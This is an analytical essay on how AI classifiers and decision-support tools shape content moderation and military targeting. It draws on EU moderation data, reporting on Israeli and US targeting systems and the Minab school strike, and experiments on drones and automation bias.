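Existing classifiers could not have solved the problem by removing tweets automatically. Only 0.29 percent of tweets were hateful, and roughly half of those were in the highest-scoring 3.2 percent of all tweets. Removing that top group would have deleted about 21 other tweets for each hateful one. Many of those other tweets were merely rude or quoted hateful language to criticize it. GPT-5.1, a language model released after the tweets were collected, also had to flag many harmless tweets to catch most of the hateful ones. Newer models may do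 better, but any model's accuracy is limited because people often disagree about which posts are hateful.

The scores were more useful for deciding what human moderators should read first. In a simulation with the number of moderators Twitter reported, this approach prevented about a quarter of users' engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80 percent of this engagement in English would have cost about 1.3 percent of the company's yearly revenue. The amount of hate a classifier helps remove therefore depends heavily on how many people the platform pays to check its results.

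### Automated decisions in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain each removal or restriction to the affected user and to send a copy to a public database. Platforms must also publish error rates for their automated moderation, and since February 2026 the largest ones have had to use a common format, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

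In September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, 43 percent of them fully automated. These figures are a poor guide to how platforms handle speech, because a large share of the decisions concern product listings on shopping services.

TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them without prior human review, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. TikTok later confirmed that 97.6 percent of the automated decisions were accurate. The 2.4 percent error rate implies about 2.5 million mistaken removals in six months.

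Facebook's EU figures show no simple link between automation and mistakes:

| Reason for removal | Removals | Automatic | Restored after complaints, per 100 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% | 1.0 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 7.6 |
| Fraud and deception | 592,544 | 54% | 12.8 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 2.5 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 4.0 |
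| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 2.8 |

Restorations are only a rough guide to mistakes. Spammers may rarely complain, some users with a good case never do, and platforms removed some of the restored items in an earlier period. The news service Agence Europe reported in February 2026 that platforms in the EU had reversed roughly 30 percent of 165 million appealed decisions over two years. That figure is also only a rough guide. People are more likely to appeal a decision they think is wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably much lower.

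### AI help for people who report posts

A platform that searches less for violations depends more on its users to report them. In November 2026, Meta made it easier for people in the EU to flag illegal content (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users*). When reporting takes less effort, moderators should expect more reports, including more weak ones.

AI could help people file better reports. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 people in Germany, who looked through a mock feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. One group had no AI. A second had an assistant that suggested which law a post broke and gave a reason. A third had one that gave arguments for and against several laws applying. The researchers set up the assistant to be wrong about one of the two illegal posts.

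When the assistant was wrong, 74 percent of the people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right law, compared with 46 percent of those who saw a single suggestion. When the assistant was right, the figures were 82 percent for people who saw both sides and 87 percent for those who saw a single suggestion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Weighing several options seems to have protected people from automation bias.

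Seeing arguments on both sides did not make people more lenient than seeing a single suggestion. In some cases the assistant pointed to a law that was too broad, and Sekwenz and colleagues counted how many people then asked for a severe measure, which they called over-removal. The share was 91.7 percent among people who saw both sides and 81.5 percent among those who saw a single suggestion. The comparison included only 102 people, and the difference was not statistically significant.

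The experiment does not show whether AI help increases over-removal compared with no help, because the researchers compared only the two AI groups on this measure. The posts it covered were also illegal, so removing them may have been reasonable. The researchers also excluded people who reported any of the ten harmless posts, even though such reports would give moderators more false positives. A follow-up could include those people and count how many harmless posts each group reports.

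## When AI finds targets faster: Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

An air strike can't be reversed the way a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Since 2023, Israel and the United States have sometimes struck several times as many targets per day as in earlier wars, and both use AI to help find targets. The operators are the intelligence officers who propose targets and the commanders who approve them.

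### From intelligence to strike

A planned air strike starts with intelligence, such as satellite images, drone footage, intercepted calls and reports from informants. Analysts use it to work out what a building is for or who a person is, and add the target to a list. Other staff check whether the intelligence is correct and up to date, and lawyers check whether the target is lawful. Planners choose an aircraft and a weapon and estimate how many civilians the strike might kill. A commander approves or rejects the strike, a crew carries it out, and analysts examine what it hit.

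Decision-support systems can speed up most of the work before a commander's decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how US forces used one such system, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed attack routes and munitions. Checking a target is harder to speed up, because evidence against striking it may be in a file that nobody has connected to the system.

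CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that with Maven, an AI system, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken about 2,000 people in 2003. The comparison comes from a demonstration several years ago and doesn't show whether the targets were any better. Satellites and communications also improved after 2003, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole hundredfold reduction in staff.

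Israel's best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends places to strike, and Lavender, which rates people. In a 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972, six intelligence officers said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence.

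### Targets per day

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares the numbers of targets that militaries announced in several campaigns. Airwars is a group that monitors civilian harm in war. The last column below divides the civilian deaths it reports by the number of targets:

| Campaign | Targets per day | Civilians killed per 100 targets |
|---|---|---|
| United States in Yemen, 2025 (52 days) | Under 20 | 26 |
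| Israel in Iran, June 2025 (12 days) | 75 | 22 |
| Israel in Gaza, October 2023 (23 days) | 478 | 42 |
| United States and Israel in Iran, 2026 (first 4 days) | 1,000 | 28 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 (first day) | 1,600 | 17 |

The figure of 1,000 for Iran is a conservative estimate. Israel announced 500 targets on the first day, and Airwars assumed that Israel kept up roughly that pace. The estimate combines two air forces that each hit about 500 targets a day, which is about as fast as Israel had worked in Gaza.

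The death rates are even less precise. Most rest on minimum counts, and the one for Iran in 2026 uses an Iranian group's count of civilians killed across the country. For Gaza, the calculation applies the average of 478 targets a day to the whole first month, in which Airwars documented more than 6,000 civilian deaths. Airwars warns that civilian harm also depends on the kind of target, the number of people nearby, the rules of engagement and the quality of intelligence. Still, targets per day vary about eightyfold between these campaigns, while deaths per 100 targets vary only two- or threefold. There is no sign that the faster campaigns killed few enough civilians per target to keep the total low.

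Counts of targets, strikes and munitions are not interchangeable, because one strike can drop several bombs and one target can take several strikes. Airwars reported that in the first days in Iran, Israel hit about 500 targets and dropped about 1,000 munitions a day. The US-led coalition fighting the Islamic State reported dropping 500 munitions in a single day at the height of its war in Iraq and Syria. That figure is not directly comparable with Gaza's 478 targets, because it counts munitions. At Israel's ratio in Iran of two munitions per target, the coalition would have hit only about 250 targets that day.

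The number of targets struck per day also doesn't account for how many opportunities there were to strike. Iran has far more military sites than the Houthis, the armed group that the United States fought in Yemen, so a commander who struck the same share of known lawful targets in both places would hit many more in Iran.

### When every target is lawful

Faster target production could increase destruction even if the software never makes a mistake. Shereshevsky (2026) presents this argument, developed with fellow legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive relative to the expected military advantage. They permit attacks on enemy forces and military sites but do not require an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have usually struck fewer targets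 than the law allows, for moral or practical reasons or because they could not find and attack them all.

Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. If a shortage of known targets was what limited an army's attacks, the army will now come closer to causing as much destruction as the law allows.

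The number of strikes depends on whichever limit is lowest: the targets that staff can find and check, the targets that aircraft can reach, or the targets that commanders want to hit. Suppose that commanders want to hit everything on the list:

| Per day | Analysts alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that staff can find and check | 100 | 400 |
| Targets that aircraft can reach | 250 | 250 |
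| Strikes | 100 | 250 |
| Share of strikes on wrong targets | 10% | 6% |
| Strikes on wrong targets | 10 | 15 |
| Strikes on lawful targets | 90 | 235 |

In this invented case, AI improves accuracy, yet strikes on wrong targets rise by half. If each lawful strike also kills one civilian who lives nearby, those deaths rise from 90 to 235. Even faster software would not raise these numbers further, because the supply of aircraft now limits the number of strikes.

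A shortage of targets restrains an army only by accident, though, and it may not protect civilians. An army that runs out of known targets can stop bombing, but it can also bomb whole districts, as air forces did in the Second World War. Fewer strikes may also prolong a war. Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without AI. He still considers the loss of restraint a more serious risk than automation bias, and he and Shany suggest stricter legal limits in response. His own experiment on approving strikes found no evidence of automation bias.

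### Did AI cause the rise?

The best evidence that finding targets used to limit the number of strikes comes from Israel. Airwars, citing +972, says the air force ran out of targets of military value in earlier fighting because it was hitting 100 to 200 a day. The Guardian reported that Israel struck 5,000 to 6,000 targets during its 51-day war in Gaza in 2014, or roughly 110 a day. In October 2023, using the Gospel AI system, it averaged more than four times as many a day for over three weeks.

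This doesn't show how good the extra targets were. The Gospel may have found valuable sites that analysts had missed, or commanders may have accepted sites they would once have thought not worth bombing. Israel's war aims had also changed. Its earlier operations in Gaza had mostly aimed to weaken Hamas, but after the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, Israel's leaders set out to destroy it. They would probably have ordered a much heavier bombardment even without AI.

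In Lebanon, Israel hit targets much faster on its record first day than over the campaign as a whole. It hit 1,600 that day, but later that week the daily count was down to 280. By the ceasefire two months later, it had announced 12,500 in total, or about 200 a day. In its 2006 war in Lebanon, before it had the Gospel, Israel attacked about 7,000 targets in 34 days, according to Amnesty International. That is also about 200 a day. The two wars may have counted targets differently, but the comparison gives no sign that AI raised the average pace. Israel probably hit so many targets on the first day in 2024 because it had spent years preparing the list.

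The United States also had targets ready when it attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Its forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), and about another 1,000 over the next three days. But the pace did not collapse as it had in Lebanon. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the count at 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. Before October 2023, air forces rarely announced more than 250 targets in a day. One would expect a sustained pace like this if AI had sped up planning, although a long enough list of prepared targets could also have kept aircraft busy for a month.

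Both militaries also had AI in 2025, but they struck more slowly than in 2026. An official at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that it was using AI from Project Maven in early 2024 to help find targets, including in Yemen. It hit fewer than 20 targets a day in Yemen in 2025. Israel had the Gospel when it struck 75 targets a day in Iran in June 2025, and it hit more than six times as many in the first days of the 2026 war. The software may have improved, but the wars were also different. In 2026 the two countries attacked Iran's leadership, navy, missile sites, air defenses and command centers together. The Americans alone used B-2 bombers, at least five types of combat jet, rocket artillery and a new attack drone.

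Other figures suggest that finding targets was not the main limit on strikes in Iran. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that Central Command claimed to generate 1,000 targets an hour. If so, its software could have supplied 24,000 a day, many times what the aircraft struck. Yet by July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, which suggests that commanders can run out of sites they consider worth striking even when software proposes targets quickly.

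AI therefore probably helped Israel keep up its pace in Gaza. In Iran it almost certainly shortened planning, but the decision to fight a large war with two air forces seems to explain more of the rise than AI does. AI may still have been necessary for that pace, since it would be hard to find 2,000 planners at short notice to do the same work.

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied a much smaller campaign, the US strikes in Somalia. She found that civilian harm rose when the military introduced Maven's early AI tools, and found no evidence that the tools reduced it. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began. The rise may therefore have little to do with AI, but it counts against the claim that AI made the strikes safer.

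### Lavender or the limits on civilian deaths

In Gaza, commanders also raised the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. The New York Times reported in 2024 that an order issued within hours of the October 7 attack let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike on an ordinary fighter. Earlier limits had been much lower. Officers who spoke to +972 described a limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant Lavender had marked, and of more than 100 for some senior commanders. The Israeli military acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed, but said its forces had followed the law.

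Critics of AI warfare tend to blame Lavender for the scale of the killing, while others blame these limits. The order setting the limits came before the army widely used Lavender. According to +972, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists only about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred names found that about 90 percent were correct. Lavender therefore cannot explain most of the deaths in those first two weeks, although the Gospel was already in use.

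After that, the two causes multiplied each other. Suppose an army makes 100 strikes that kill two civilians each, or 200 in all. A target list long enough for 500 such strikes raises the deaths to 1,000, and so does a looser limit that raises the deaths per strike to ten. Both changes together raise the total to 5,000. Each change alone would have added only 800 deaths, and the other 3,200 added deaths require both, so it is misleading to ask which one explains the toll.

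Commanders also decided how high a score made someone a target. One officer told +972 that on days with too few targets, they attacked people with lower scores because their superiors kept demanding more targets. If this account is right, pressure from above lowered the action threshold. Lavender made this easy because lowering a cutoff immediately produces more names, much as it produces more removals on a social media platform. Without such a score, analysts would have had to build a case against each new person.

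Officers also said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer working eight hours a day could review 37,000 names in 26 days, compared with more than 2,300 days at half an hour per name. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, about 3,700 people did not belong on the list. The officers were anonymous, and the military disputes their accounts, saying that analysts must examine each target independently.

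### Human decisions and precision

The US military also stresses that people remain in charge. In a video reported in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), Admiral Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days, which helped leaders make better decisions faster. He also credited the campaign's progress partly to its precision.

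A military can produce targets faster and still have a person approve each strike. In the invented example above, a person could approve all 250. That approval is a safeguard only if the person has the time, the information and the freedom to say no. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that what they are shown is a lawful military target.

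Precision can mean that a missile lands where the crew aimed it, or that the target was the right one. Modern weapons are very good at hitting where they are aimed, and AI might well improve the choice of targets because it can read more intelligence than any analyst could. But Dorsey and Moffett argue that AI widens the range of things armies treat as targets, so it may produce more targets without making targeting more accurate. They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran. That total also depends on the number of strikes, so it can't show whether AI made targeting more accurate.

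To measure accuracy, militaries would have to investigate after a strike whom they killed and whether each target was what they thought. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that without such checks nobody can say whether AI tools make things better or worse. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

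### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the 2026 war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and other counts reach about 180. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by late November, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to journalists.

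The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall appeared between them sometime from 2013 to 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's target database still listed the school as part of the base. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterward, but nobody corrected the entry.

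The missiles appear to have hit the place the planners chose, so the mistake was in the choice of target. That mistake also predated the AI. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it (republished in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*). They said Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked alongside Maven, helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* likewise blamed the people who reviewed the target.

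In September, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had nonetheless found an overreliance on AI, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. According to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan but detailed summary of that reporting, Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the school. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

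These findings can all be true. AI did not put the school on the list, but people may have checked the list less carefully because they thought the software was checking it. That would be a form of automation bias in which operators rely on the software for a warning it doesn't give. Suppose 1 percent of the records in a target database are out of date. If the software catches 80 percent of those, an unflagged record has about a 0.2 percent chance of being out of date. If the software doesn't look for them, the chance is still 1 percent. Over 1,000 strikes, staff who wrongly believe the software is checking would expect about two such mistakes but make about ten.

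Speed and staffing may have mattered more than the software. Bloomberg reported, according to Erfan, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Analysts could not update all of the target information before the attack began, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which draws on a CNN report. Vetting, a separate check on the accuracy of the intelligence, is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered it.

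However, earlier reviews, done before the rush to war, had also missed the mistake. In July, KEYT quoted an official as saying that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. A slower campaign would have given staff more time to compare old and new satellite images, but they might have approved the school as a target again. Nobody can be confident that the strike would have been avoided without AI.

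After the attack, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It could prevent strikes by checking targets quickly. In Minab it would have helped only if someone had connected it to the analyst's 2019 note or to recent images showing the playground.

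## Whether drones and AI advice make people readier to approve force

Experiments can test whether a technology makes people readier to use force by holding the situation fixed and changing only the technology. Strike counts from real wars can't isolate this effect, because governments often change their aims and equipment at the same time. Researchers ran such experiments first on drones and later on AI advice.

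A drone has no crew, so a government that sends one into danger risks only a machine. Critics argue that this makes force too easy to choose. In the threshold formula, a drone lowers k, the burden of acting on the side that acts, but leaves C, the harm from a wrong strike, unchanged. In the earlier invented example, halving k increased interventions by half and more than doubled the wrong ones.

Drones also save money. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs $17 million, while a Predator drone that does similar work costs just over $4 million. But lives probably matter more to leaders than money. After Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an air strike.

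### Sending a drone or a pilot

In a typical survey experiment on drones, everyone reads about the same mission, but the researchers randomly vary whether it uses a drone or a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg cites several studies, including survey experiments that Walsh and Schulzke published in 2018, as evidence that Americans are more likely to support sending drones. Suppose 50 of 100 people back a mission with a crewed aircraft and 60 of 100 back it with a drone. The extra ten would support force only because nobody on their own side is at risk, so the drone would add support for force rather than just substitute for the crewed aircraft. However, these experiments measure the views of the public, who don't order strikes.

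For his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), the political scientist Lin-Greenberg used surveys and wargames to test whether drones make people readier to start an operation. His participants included people with military experience. He concluded that drones would make military confrontations more frequent, mainly because leaders would no longer fear the political consequences of casualties.

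However, some players who could send either a crewed or an uncrewed bomber chose the crewed one to show they had "skin in the game", according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Many teams asked to send both. Sending a drone puts no crew at risk, which is a drawback when the flight is meant to convince a rival that you are serious.

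Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes research by Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald, who found that soldiers trusted crewed aircraft more than drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding.

### After a rival shoots it down

*Game of Drones* (2019) describes Lin-Greenberg's best-known wargames, which tested whether people retaliate differently for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft. He ran them in fall 2017 at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard with 28 people who had military experience, whom he randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations center. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had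 died. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response.

| Recommended response | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crewed plane (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, posturing or other response without strikes | 4 | 0 |

The teams that lost a drone proposed measures such as a protest at the United Nations, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. They worried about looking weak, but one player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

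Seven teams is a small sample, but the split is hard to attribute to luck. If three of the seven teams would have proposed strikes whichever aircraft they lost, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so American deaths can't fully explain the difference.

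Two real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet incident killed a pilot and was the second shootdown in two months, so this comparison is much less clean than the wargame.

Milder retaliation doesn't necessarily mean less force overall. Suppose a government would send crewed aircraft into 20 disputes and drones into 60, and rivals shoot down one aircraft in five:

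| | Crewed aircraft | Drones | Drones, if rivals shoot more readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes with flights | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Aircraft lost | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Share of losses that lead to strikes | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Retaliatory strikes | 3 | 3 | 6 |

In the second column, the government is three times as likely to send a drone and a third as likely to retaliate if it loses one, so the number of strikes doesn't change. The last column adds the other side's response. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expect little retaliation.

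His more recent book, *The Remote Revolution*, also argues that drones have both effects. In Dizikes (2025), *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says countries are using military force in a wider range of situations, though these confrontations don't necessarily escalate. Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about the book, says the likely result is more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. This resembles Chicago's first phase with Tasers, when officers used force more often but many Taser uses replaced something else.

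### Time to watch

Defenders of drones reply that a remote crew can keep watching without risking their own lives, while a soldier who thinks a man is about to shoot has to decide at once. Lin-Greenberg argues in his dissertation that intelligence from drones can help leaders make more measured decisions and choose targets more narrowly.

This is plausible, but watching can also add strikes. Suppose an operator strikes only when at least 70 percent sure that someone is a fighter, and a drone always lets the operator watch long enough to find out. If each of 100 people has a 75 percent chance of being a fighter, an operator without the drone strikes all 100 and is wrong 25 times, while an operator with it strikes only the 75 fighters. But if each person has a 60 percent chance, the operator without the drone strikes nobody, and the operator with it strikes the 60 fighters.

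Real surveillance doesn't always show whether someone is a target, either. A crew that watches someone all day has more chances to rule them out, but also more chances to see something ambiguous and take it as hostile. The shootdown wargames can't show which effect is larger, because the lost aircraft was unarmed and nobody had to decide whether a person on the ground was a target.

### Strikes proposed by AI

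AI advice doesn't protect officers from enemy fire, so if it makes them readier to strike, it must do so in some other way. Critics mostly worry about automation bias.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested this in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system for the experiments. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic design, in which either AI or human analysts supply intelligence about a target and participants judge it.

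Shereshevsky reports that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, Shereshevsky calls this reluctance algorithm aversion and says that "explainable AI" features reduced it.

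Explanation therefore raised approval of AI-sourced strikes relative to those from human analysts. It removed a source of reluctance here, although explainable AI is often proposed as a safeguard against blind trust. That could be an improvement if the reluctance was unjustified. Explanations that help officers spot bad targets should raise approval of sound strikes and lower approval of unsound ones, whereas explanations that only make officers easier to persuade would raise approval of both.

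Officers can also trust AI less than a human analyst and still trust it too much. Suppose 95 of every 100 targets from analysts are sound, but only 60 of every 100 from AI, and officers approve 80 of the analysts' targets and 70 of the AI's. At least ten of the AI targets they approve are unsound, while all 80 of the analысts' targets they approve could be sound. Comparing AI advice with human advice therefore can't show whether officers have automation bias, because that depends on how accurate the AI is, which the comparison doesn't measure.

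Senior American officers also say they are cautious about lethal AI. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a described system to see which ones affect people's answers. The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it was non-lethal in purpose, more precise, and subject to human control and international oversight. However, these are stated attitudes, and an officer who distrusts AI in general might still approve a particular strike.

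### When a label has no visible effect

Few military experiments compare AI advice with no advice at all. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with 81 Australian trainee officers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner covering a patrol from 500 meters away and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The trainee could shoot him by clicking on him. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

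The labels had no statistically significant effect on how often trainees made the correct decision. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees, who knew the labels could be wrong, may have relied on their own eyes instead.

The task was hard enough that advice could have helped. In the first set of clips, trainees did much worse when the man held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in the sharper footage trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when he held a rifle and only about 29 percent when he held a camera. They would then have shot most of the men with cameras, and a correct label could have prevented many of those mistakes. But with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the labels in either direction.

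### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, participants had the less violent task of telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones by their wing taper, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either well tested or still in testing.

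| Share of answers changed after advice | 236 cadets | 702 members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Source described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Source described as still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The summary tables in the same paper give overall rates about twice as high, 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for the public, but the proportional difference between the groups is similar. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when they heard that the source was well tested. We'd want people using a decision-support system to respond this way, provided it really has been well tested.

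Kahn and colleagues' measures of automation bias and algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. They counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, and they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what one would expect if those rounds were included, given 236 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice 44 percent of the time. The advice was right in about half of the trials, or roughly 258, and Kahn and colleagues counted 229 of those as rejections of correct advice. Cadets almost certainly didn't dismiss nine in ten correct recommendations, because they had classified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice and so usually had the right answer already and no reason to switch. The finding that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time is therefore weak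 evidence of algorithm aversion.

The automation-bias figures, 3.9 percent for cadets and 9 percent for the public, understate how often people switched to wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. If the AI gave wrong advice in half of the rounds, cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time when they received it, and the public about 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues' adjusted estimates for rounds with wrong advice are almost the same, at 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

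The cadets may owe their advantage to military training, but the study can't establish that. They volunteered for the survey, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent correct when practicing, compared with 52 percent for the public, although their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

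The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It found that reliance on AI first rose and then leveled off as people knew more about it. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, perhaps because they knew enough to be impressed but not enough to recognize its limits.

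If this pattern also holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make some of them more trusting of it than no training would. The pattern is less certain for experts, because the sample included few of them. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly, though the researchers' measure of expertise also included familiarity and experience.

Both biases can lead to a wrongful attack. In 2003, errors in the automated identification system of Patriot air-defense missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Greater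 trust in automation would have made the Patriot accidents more likely but might have saved the airliner.

### What the experiments leave out

The aircraft study probably made automation bias look weaker than it would be in regular use, because participants saw at most ten recommendations and, on average, half of the advice was wrong. An officer in a real campaign may see hundreds of recommendations, nearly all of which seem right. That officer has good reason to trust the next one, but may also stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

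The aircraft task included time pressure, but a limit of 7 seconds on one picture is different from a long shift with more cases than anyone can review properly. An experiment also can't easily recreate the pressure of a superior demanding more targets, which officers in Gaza said they faced. Participants who know researchers are studying their decisions may also be more careful than they would be at work.

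This is one possible explanation for why the Israeli experiments found caution, while officers told +972 that they had approved Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, individual officers might have been as cautious as the experiments suggest, but their commanders had already made the main decision.

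The comparison with a human analyst is also limited because it only shows how people respond when both sources propose the same strike. AI may also propose strikes that no analyst would have had time to find. Without AI, those targets would get no recommendation and usually no strike. If officers approve 60 percent of these strikes, all of those approvals are added interventions, even if officers would have approved 80 percent on the same advice from a person. The aircraft study had a condition without advice, but its participants couldn't revise their answers, so it can't show how often people would have changed their minds unprompted.

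### More caution, more strikes

Officers can be more cautious about each AI recommendation and still approve far more strikes. The table below uses Shereshevsky's illustration of 100 targets a year from a human process and 50 a day from AI, with invented approval rates:

| | Human analysts | AI, with cautious officers | AI, after explanations close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets proposed in a year | 100 | 18,250 | 18,250 |
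| Share approved | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Strikes approved | 80 | 10,950 | 14,600 |

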